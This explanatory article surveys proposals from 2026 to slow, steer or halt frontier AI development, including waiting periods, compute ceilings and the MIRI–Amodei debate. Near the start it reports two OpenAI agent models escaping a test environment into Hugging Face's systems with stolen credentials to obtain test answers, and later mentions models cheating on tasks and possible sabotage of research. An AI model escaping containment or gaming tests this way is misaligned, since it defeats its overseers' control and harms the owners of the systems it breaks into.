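# Restraining AI development without halting it: slowing the pace, requiring safety methods and restricting lines of research

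## What does it mean to restrain AI development without halting it?

A policy restrains AI development if it makes the most capable AI models improve more slowly, or in different directions, than their developers would otherwise choose. A complete halt is one such policy, but many of the proposals made in 2026 are less strict. They would slow all development, reserve some computing power for safety research, require evidence of safety before a company goes further, or ban certain lines of research while others continue. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, calls all such policies "capability restraint". He argues that it can involve "actively steering" development as well as stopping it or letting it proceed.

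### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The developer first runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the network while an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. Later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to a good score. Running the finished model is called inference. Answering a paying customer is external inference, but companies also run models for their own purposes, to write code or to produce data for training the next model.

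The inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The same chips can largely be used for either training or inference, so a company must keep deciding how much compute to sell and how much to use for its next model. Compute is the easiest input to observe. Carlsmith points out that the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of firms, including the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

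Algorithms are harder to control than chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no further progress. Carlsmith expects the rate to fall if developers had less compute for experiments, but a rule about chips alone would still not determine how fast models improve.

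AI models now do part of AI research themselves. The think tank IFP splits the work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth trying). For engineering, it cites an Anthropic test in which the company's models beat humans at speeding up a model's training within the same fixed time. The evidence on taste is weaker. In a project on an open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days for the work, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. Anthropic was testing its own products in both cases, and two researchers are a small comparison group.

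If AI systems did all of this work, they would design and build more capable successors with no human involved. This would be full recursive self-improvement, and the worry is that each generation might produce the next one faster. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation of AI research could come by 2028, according to IFP. In a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. People disagree about whether today's partial automation already speeds up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

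Restraint became a pressing question in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, working as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw and then used stolen credentials. On OpenAI's early account, they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being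 Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints the letter and points out that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, did call for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI was playing a growing part in building AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could repeat the Hugging Face break-in on the scale of the whole internet. At the end of November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law and called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

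### Five kinds of restraint

Under a **pace limit**, the state slows the improvement of frontier models without saying what kind of research developers may do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, for example, that when companies use models for AI research, they use only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Their researchers could still study whatever they liked, but with older and weaker AI assistants.

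An **allocation rule** reserves a share of compute, money or staff for named purposes. The same group of forecasters proposes that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on external inference and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. A company following this rule would keep its customers and most of its revenue but lose most of its capacity to build a successor.

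A **method mandate** requires developers to use a given safety technique or meet a given safety standard. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* summarises one version, a system of checkpoints in Amodei's September essay. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before taking the model further or deploying it. Such a rule does not directly limit speed, since a developer that already had the evidence could continue without delay.

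A **research restriction** bans or licenses specific lines of research and leaves others unrestricted. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Aguirre to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Such a law would still let a laboratory work at full speed on a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith suspects that narrow tools would replace less of what general systems offer than supporters of such proposals tend to hope.

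A **full halt** stops all further improvement of frontier models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from US members of Congress Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would be temporary, but it would be a full halt while it lasted. AI Futures Project notes that even if a halt required companies to devote all their compute to external inference, human engineers would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

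| Kind of rule | What the state fixes | What developers still decide | What makes it stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace limit | How fast models may improve | What to study | Longer waits, weaker research assistants |
| Allocation rule | How compute, money or staff divide | What to do within each share | Larger reserved shares |
| Method mandate | The safety technique or standard | Topic and speed, once they comply | A higher standard, or more techniques |
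| Research restriction | Which lines are closed or need a licence | Everything on the open lines | More lines, or more important ones |
| Full halt | That no frontier model improves | How to use existing models | A longer duration |

The rules in the table differ in kind, and each kind can be mild or severe. AI Futures Project's nine-month pace limit is demanding. Anthropic has adopted a much gentler one as an experiment: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, finds the offer almost worthless. A one-month halt might burden a developer less than a ten-year allocation rule. Tightening a rule can also turn it into a different kind. If the required age of AI research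 assistants rises until no model qualifies, the pace limit becomes a ban on automated AI research. Similarly, an allocation rule becomes a halt if its external-inference minimum is raised to 100%.

A state can also combine these kinds of restraint. AI Futures Project combines a minimum for external inference with a minimum for safety research, and would also accept the safety minimum alongside its nine-month rule. IFP's suggestion combines a threshold with a reallocation. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and above the threshold companies would have incentives to move compute and talent into wider use of AI or into making further automation safe. IFP adds that this "paced" research might still bring much faster improvement than today's. Restraint slows development relative to what would have happened without it, so if automation speeds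 up research enough, a year under restraint could still bring more change than earlier years did.

### Three senses of "slowing down"

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) distinguishes three things that people might mean by "slowing down AI". The plainest is that AI progress as a whole slows, as it would if general funding for AI fell. The second is that effort moves from work that leads more directly to danger toward other work. For example, widespread concern about very large models might lead people and funders to take up different projects. The third is that whole categories of work stop until there is strong confidence that they are safe, as when researchers agree that certain systems pose catastrophic risks and should wait, though Grace notes that for some systems the wait might never end.

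Lower overall speed corresponds to the pace limit. An allocation rule tries to bring about the shift of effort by law, though a research restriction can have the same result, since people who may not work on one thing will mostly work on another. Stopping categories of work until they are safe takes two of the five rules together. A research restriction closes the category, and something like a method mandate sets the condition for reopening it. Grace's list has no separate entry for a full halt, which is a limiting case reached either when overall speed falls to zero or when the halted category grows to include every frontier model.

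Grace's three senses of slowing AI down describe outcomes, which funders, scientists and companies can all produce without any law. She thinks such restraint is far more ordinary than its critics suppose, and points to nuclear energy, human cloning and early research on recombinant DNA. The five rules are government policies, so they don't always correspond to her outcomes. A method mandate, for example, may produce any of the three or none, depending on how hard the standard is to meet.

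### Where a milder rule becomes a halt

A rule written as a narrow restriction on research can in effect halt AI development. Suppose a legislature bans only the training of new general-purpose networks with as much compute as today's frontier models used. Work on chip design, on applications and on understanding existing models could continue. But if every substantial gain depends on training runs of that size, no developer can lawfully build a better frontier model.

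The number of lines of research a law leaves open therefore matters less than whether any of them leads to a more capable frontier model, and that can change. By the estimate Carlsmith cites, eight months of better algorithms would let the largest permitted run achieve what a run twice its size achieves now. The halt would gradually become a pace limit unless the legislature lowered the ceiling, which is why Carlsmith suggests that limits on compute could tighten over time. A ban on using AI in AI research would return the work to human speed without stopping it, and how much this slowed research would depend on how much AI was contributing. AI Futures Project expects that people who doubt recursive self-improvement might accept a limit on AI research assistants because they think it would change little.

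A safety standard that no developer can yet meet raises the same difficulty. In October 2025, a group that included prominent AI researchers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Until both conditions were met, the ban would halt development of superintelligence but still allow work on less capable AI.

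Whether a numerical safety standard slows AI development or halts it depends on the number chosen. AI Futures Project discusses a rule requiring each frontier company to keep the risk of an irreversible AI takeover to roughly 1% a month. The group calls this risk enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also warns that companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve. A law that applied the aviation figure to AI today would very probably amount to a full halt.

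Unlike an outright ban, a restriction based on an unmet safety standard is one that developers can lift through their own work. This gives them a reason to fund the necessary safety research if they believe the standard is within reach. Amodei's November proposal could work as either an achievable standard or an effective ban. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, and he left a qualified agency to set those thresholds.

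## Why steer research instead of only slowing it or stopping it?

Slowing AI research postpones dangerous systems, while steering it changes how much people know about safety when those systems arrive. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development, by which he meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), reprints Bostrom's passage and comments on it. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and he feared that a single breach of a ban on the most destructive technologies could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which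 came first.

In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg states the principle: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." This principle supports steering research only if the order in which technologies arrive affects risk, people can influence that order, and they can tell protective work from dangerous work.

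### Does the order of arrival matter?

Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements off the planet, and a nuclear war would have been less likely to end it. Nobody can test these counterfactuals, but they illustrate that a protective technology reduces harm only once it exists. Protective technologies include safety technologies, which modify the hazardous thing itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant; defensive technologies, which guard people against it; and substitutes, which make it unnecessary, as petroleum products did with whale oil.

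Putting protection first does not help, however, if no adequate protection exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for an international halt, makes this argument. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect advanced AI to produce at least one technology that is cheap to attack with and infeasible to defend against. They suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might by hardening computer networks, attackers may be ahead for a time.

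This is a serious objection to steering toward defensive technology. It has less force against AI safety research, most of which aims to change the AI system itself so that it does not attack anyone. MIRI also wants safety research to come first, since its proposed halt would last until people can develop superintelligence safely. Both sides therefore accept that the order of research matters, and a halt is an extreme way of changing it, because one line of work stops while another catches up.

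### Can anyone change the order?

Bostrom later proposed the technology completion conjecture, under which, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg reviews many attempts to ban or control technologies and finds none that was fully effective. He predicts that somebody will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that are cheap, small and hard to monitor, regardless of the law. Sometimes several inventors also reach the same result at nearly the same time because its preconditions are in place, which leaves little room to change the order in which technologies arrive.

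But the conjecture concerns the very long run and does not determine the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg notes that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and that some are not built until long after they become possible. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. The delay shows that the timing was not fixed, but because it came from neglect, it does not show that a government could have controlled the timing.

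Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can defeat them. He also suggests, though only as a plausible case, that opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even though no legislature banned them directly. If he is right, commercial potential depends partly on public attitudes and policy, and a state can change it.

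According to Sandberg, bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Frontier AI meets the first condition for as long as it needs huge data centres, but it plainly fails the second, and a single authority exists only within individual countries. Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and commercialisation more than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly, in organisations that try to obey the law, and depend on society for money and prestige. This favours steering, because redirecting the staff of a few well-known companies for some years is much less demanding than suppressing an idea everywhere and permanently.

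### Can anyone tell protective work from dangerous work?

Nielsen considers this the weakest part of the doctrine. People often shorten the doctrine to "prefer defensive technologies to offensive ones", but well-informed people disagree about which is which. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield appeared defensive, but many analysts argued that it would have made an American first strike more likely by reducing the threat of retaliation. Vaccines can support a biological attack by protecting the attacker's own population. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, among the things not to develop, while others regard it as protection against global warming.

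Bostrom's 2002 paper named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting, because it could help with other threats such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call such work protective, and he wonders whether these judgements simply follow whichever danger people are discussing at the time. If a legislature had written the paper's list of technologies to promote into law, it would have subsidised the technology that the proposals of 2026 try to restrain.

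Nielsen gives only a partial answer. With existing technologies, it is often reasonably clear what reduces risk, as with flame-retardant building materials or better aircraft safety engineering. Mistakes come from long-run forecasts about new technologies, so he recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different outlooks. An AI regulator would have a somewhat easier task than Bostrom's, because it would sort projects within one field and could revise the list every year. But even within AI, it can be unclear whether a project reduces risk, because safety research can also improve capabilities, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes it a more useful product. The amount of spillover depends on the kind of research and determines how much steering can achieve.

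### A small model of steering and its limits

This model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Developers spend a fraction *f* of their research effort on safety, and a share *q* of that safety work also makes models more capable. Safety then progresses at the rate *f*, and capabilities at the rate (1 − *f*) + *qf*, the effort aimed directly at capabilities plus the spillover from safety work.

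If safety must advance at one third of the rate of capabilities, then 3*f* = 1 − *f* + *qf*, so *f* = 1/(4 − *q*).

| Spillover *q* | Effort that must go to safety | Resulting speed of capability progress | Safety share that would halve capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% of full speed | 50% |
| 0.5 | about 29% | about 86% | 100% |
| 1 | about 33% | 100% | No share is enough |

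Even if every piece of safety work also improved capabilities, this spillover would only raise the share of effort that developers must reserve for safety from a quarter to a third. A general slowdown cannot achieve the required ratio of safety progress to capability progress, because it slows both equally. If every researcher worked half as many hours, any given level of capability would take twice as long to reach, and developers would have no more safety knowledge when they reached it. On these assumptions, steering is the better policy, and a developer could comply with it without slowing down much.

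The model's weakness is that it treats effort as a substitute for time. Some research must be done in sequence, because the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose safety requires eight such experiments of three months each, or two years in total, and developers at full speed will reach a dangerous level of capability in one year. Hiring more safety researchers doesn't shorten those two years. Moving a quarter of the effort to safety helps only because it takes that effort away from capabilities, and with no spillover it delays the dangerous level from twelve months to sixteen. Capability progress must halve to allow the full two years. As the last column shows, reallocation can achieve this easily when there is no spillover, only by taking all the effort when *q* is 0.5, and never when *q* is 1. In that last case only a direct slowdown helps, and it must spare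 the safety experiments, because a rule that also doubled their length would gain nothing.

The model also leaves out safety researchers' need for something to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 for this reason. AI models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares working on their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, the value of an extra year depends on when it comes, and an early slowdown may waste some of the time it gains.

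### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that if people never have enough time at one stage of AI development to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something that kills or disempowers them. Handing the research to AI systems speeds it up, but how much time those systems have still matters. Some opponents of restraint admit that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by slowing down a great deal. Carlsmith says that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. This argument won't persuade anyone who finds the scenarios unrealistic, an objection he deliberately sets aside. It also supports preparing to slow down more strongly than slowing down immediately. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes", so that governments can slow development if the evidence of danger grows.

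Even with perfect cooperation, delay would lead to avoidable deaths if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and protect civilisation from other disasters. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%. He roughly estimates that even if superintelligence eliminated all these deaths and this risk, another year of delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

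The answer depends on the death rate. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and uses a rate of 2.5% a year, assuming they have forty years left on average. He concludes that they would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most. If a year of delay cut the risk from AI from 10% to 8%, the two-point gain would exceed both of Carlsmith's rates but not Bostrom's. Carlsmith believes Bostrom's figure is too high, but concedes that he has not fully worked out why their figures differ.

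On either calculation, the case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls, not how high it is. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with campaigners who would wait for a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, since at some point another year of waiting does more harm than good. This is also a reason to steer research during a slowdown, because the more safety work people do in each year of delay, the faster the risk falls and the longer the delay remains worthwhile. A pause without safety work would be hard to justify for long, unless people used it for something else that lowered the risk.

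Carlsmith wants a system that can stop dangerous work, let safety research continue, and approve the next step once a developer presents a good enough safety case. He expects the same checks to apply at each new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes.

Carlsmith gives several ways restraint could do more harm than good, and concentration of power worries him most. He considers this manageable within one country, because a regulator can approve or halt AI development without owning any AI, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. But hostile countries have no neutral regulator. The people assessing an American safety case would see American trade secrets, and some of them might work for China. This creates pressure either to merge everything into one international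 project or to let one dominant power enforce the rules on everyone else. Restraint could also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. It could build up an "overhang" of unused progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once when the restraint ends. Checking that nobody is secretly improving algorithms would also require surveillance that he finds far scarier than monitoring chips.

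He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He therefore rejects the advice that people worried about AI should abandon technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. If restraint is likely to fail after a few years, the outcome depends heavily on what researchers learn in the meantime.

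### MIRI's halt against Amodei's steering

Scher and colleagues argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people have dealt with its catastrophic risks. Their agreement would stop progress toward it worldwide, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing models and narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, and that theirs would forgo benefits, burden industry, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider the present course worse, even in its risk of authoritarian abuse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

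Amodei rejects a halt because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that they could not. At this stage he wants to slow development as well as steer it, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He has a stake in the question because a halt would deprive his company of its next products, but his arguments can be judged separately from his interests. He and MIRI disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, how much would be lost through delay, and what rivals would do.

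Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Amodei said in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. MIRI grants that a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but is not confident that it would be enough. It notes that developers have failed to solve problems easier than alignment: users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. MIRI also doubts that AI can do the alignment research quickly, because early systems may not be able to solve the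 problem and systems clever enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build.

Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. The complaint has some merit. Researchers learn a great deal from current models, which is a reason to expect progress but not to expect enough of it within two years. MIRI's evidence also has a gap, because failures by companies in a commercial race are a poor guide to what an unhurried, well-funded programme could do. Both sides need to know how much a year of research lowers the risk, which is hard to measure for systems that do not exist yet.

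Häggström argues that uncertainty favours stopping. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He reads Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, which leaves the car heading for an edge that the driver cannot see. The comparison holds if driving slowly does nothing to clear the fog. Amodei's case rests on the claim that slowing down does help, because researchers learn from each generation of models how the next might fail. But this assumes that the warnings come before the disaster, and MIRI researchers say that nobody can yet reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities.

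The harm from delaying AI depends on how long the delay lasts. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. MIRI answers that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that society imposes strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely. Carlsmith's rates for existential risk from other causes and for ordinary mortality help explain the disagreement. Suppose a thirty-year halt removed a 10% risk entirely. By simple addition, it would expose humanity to about 3 percentage points of existential risk from other causes, which is still a clear gain for the long-term future. But people now alive would face about 22 points of ordinary mortality that they would have avoided if superintelligence had abolished death. Someone who counts future generations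 can accept that halt, while someone who counts only the living would prefer a much shorter delay.

Amodei and MIRI agree that if only cautious countries stop, others will carry on, and that the time gained depends on how far behind those others are. Amodei concludes that democracies have to keep building AI, while MIRI concludes that the United States and China must lead a worldwide agreement. MIRI expects the political will to appear once leaders understand the danger.

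Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that each side will race whatever the other does. In his example, the probability of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing looks better than waiting if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each country may therefore prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if one government does not believe in the danger at all.

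Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. MIRI has a further reason not to delay a halt, which is that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training, and the spread of chips makes both harder to monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026), from MIRI's governance team, examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Such developments would be a problem for anyone who plans to steer research now and stop it later if necessary.

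The difficulty of alignment also affects what a single company should do. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes urging careful companies to stop on their own. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander reasons that a global pause probably won't happen, and that survival would then depend largely on companies that take alignment seriously. This argument is much weaker if alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions, since those companies would then fail too. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a middle course, a conditional pause in which a company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Irving admits that such a pause is not necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional one. The company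 would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

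## How would a limit on the speed of AI development work?

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress as directly as the speed of a car, so a law that limits that pace has to control something that affects it. Two designs from 2026 set a minimum age for the AI models that companies use as research assistants. Another design caps the compute used in a single training run.

### A waiting period between one model and the next

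Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can be used to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and starts when training ends. During the wait, staff can test the new model and secure it against theft, while capability research continues with older models. Staff may then use the new model in that research and to help build a successor, which is subject to the same wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, adds that Anthropic exempts safety work and that Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the legal wait.

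Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control. Without the wait, a sufficiently capable model could start developing its successor the day its own training ended, and several generations might follow before anyone had properly examined the first.

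If each generation of models must wait *w* days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 365/*w* generations a year, or about 26 with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. A company would reach these maximums only if building a model took no time. If building the successor takes another *b* days after the wait, the number falls to 365/(*w* + *b*).

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of its models. It can complete about 3.0 generations a year with no rule, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If AI assistants cut the building time to ten days, it could complete 36 generations a year with no rule, 15 with the short wait and fewer than four with the long one. Both examples somewhat overstate the effect of the wait, since people and older models can begin on the successor while the newest model is idle. But the same wait slows development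 far more once AI does most of the work.

New models could still appear more than 365/*w* times a year, because a company might develop two lines of models side by side and release from each alternately. But the wait limits how fast improvements can build on one another, because no model can benefit from an assistant less than *w* days old.

A limit on how many times a year a company may improve its model would not limit the size of each improvement. Twenty-six improvements of 20% each multiply a model's ability by about 114. Four improvements would have the same effect if each multiplied it by about 3.3. A company allowed only four a year therefore has a reason to make each one as large as it can. Amodei argues for slowing down partly because researchers learn from one generation of models how the next might fail, but they would learn less if the next generation were very different.

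A law would also need to define when the wait starts. Anthropic applies its wait to each model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that updated one model every week could claim that no single update advanced the frontier, or that training had never ended, so the law would have to count the total change since the last wait.

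### The nine-month lag rule

AI Futures Project suggests a minimum age of nine months for AI research assistants, which is in effect a much longer waiting period and would allow about 1.3 generations a year. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also considers capping an assistant's measured capability instead of setting a minimum age. The group thinks the cap would have to be fairly high if one country adopted it alone and never raised it.

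With the lag, the public would probably get a new model before the company used it in its own research. The gap could be months, which would give outsiders time to find out what the model could do. The rule would also delay the point when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to serve the system's own goals.

The rule has the most effect if AI speeds up research quickly. On the day it takes effect, every assistant that researchers may use during the next nine months already exists, so a breakthrough made in the first month cannot speed up research in the second.

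A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let *C*(*t*) be the ability of the best model at time *t*, and let *L* be the minimum age of an assistant. Suppose that human researchers contribute nothing and that ability grows at the rate *k* × *C*(*t* − *L*), in proportion to the ability of the best permitted assistant. With no minimum age, growth is exponential. The table shows the factor by which ability would grow in the first nine months of each rule, if it had grown exponentially until the rule began.

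| Doubling time without a rule | No rule | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 8 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 month | 512 | about 130 | 11 | 2.0 |

The nine-month lag keeps growth below a doubling in every row. During the first nine months, researchers get the same succession of assistants as they had over the previous nine, so they repeat the same absolute gain, which cannot be larger than their starting level. Growth then speeds up again as better assistants become old enough to use.

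The table also helps explain why sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept the rule, as AI Futures Project expects. A sceptic, who expects the top row, gives up little by accepting it, while someone who expects the bottom row gets a great deal of protection. The sceptic still loses something, though, and even a small loss would matter to a company that believed its rivals were cheating.

The calculation exaggerates the effect on current research, where people still do much of the work. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to the Straits Times. If that is right, taking away all AI help would slow Anthropic to a little over half its present speed. A rule that only replaced the newest assistants with older ones would slow it less.

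AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to compare the lag rule with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which the next section covers. It projects that progress under the lag rule would be faster at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones. The group sees this as an advantage because it thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety work. But it ranks the lag rule below a well-run system of risk assessments, and says it hasn't evaluated the rule in as much depth as its main proposals.

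### A ceiling on training compute

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations in one training run. A developer can estimate that number before starting by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the ceiling were lower than that, the developer would have to use fewer chips or end the run sooner.

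A fixed ceiling on training compute stops training runs from growing but does not stop algorithms from improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the effective size of the largest permitted run would still grow about 2.8-fold a year. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling by about 65% a year to cancel that growth, or by about 40% a year to halve its rate. These figures are very uncertain because the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so cancelling the growth could take an annual cut of anything from 45% to 81%.

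The website Keep The Future Human, which favours building tool AI over general systems, says that under a cap, companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. It presents this as good for business, and it may be, but it would also make the cap less effective. Companies could use the chips they no longer need for one giant run to carry out thousands of experiments on algorithms. If AI assistants speed up those experiments, the eight months will shrink, and the cap will weaken just when a minimum age for assistants would have its greatest effect. A government worried about both larger runs and faster research might want both rules.

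The ceiling also has to apply to all the compute that has gone into a model, not just the compute used in a single run. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and continue from the same point in what it called a new run. Even with this rule, a developer could still get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer.

A state could try to avoid these difficulties by limiting capability itself. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed safety standards tied to capability thresholds, with capability measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to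 InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its own internal code. The score is therefore a poor basis for a speed limit, at least until companies agree on a common test.

### When should a limit begin?

AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting strict limits now would clearly do good on balance, while others expect it to be neutral or slightly good.

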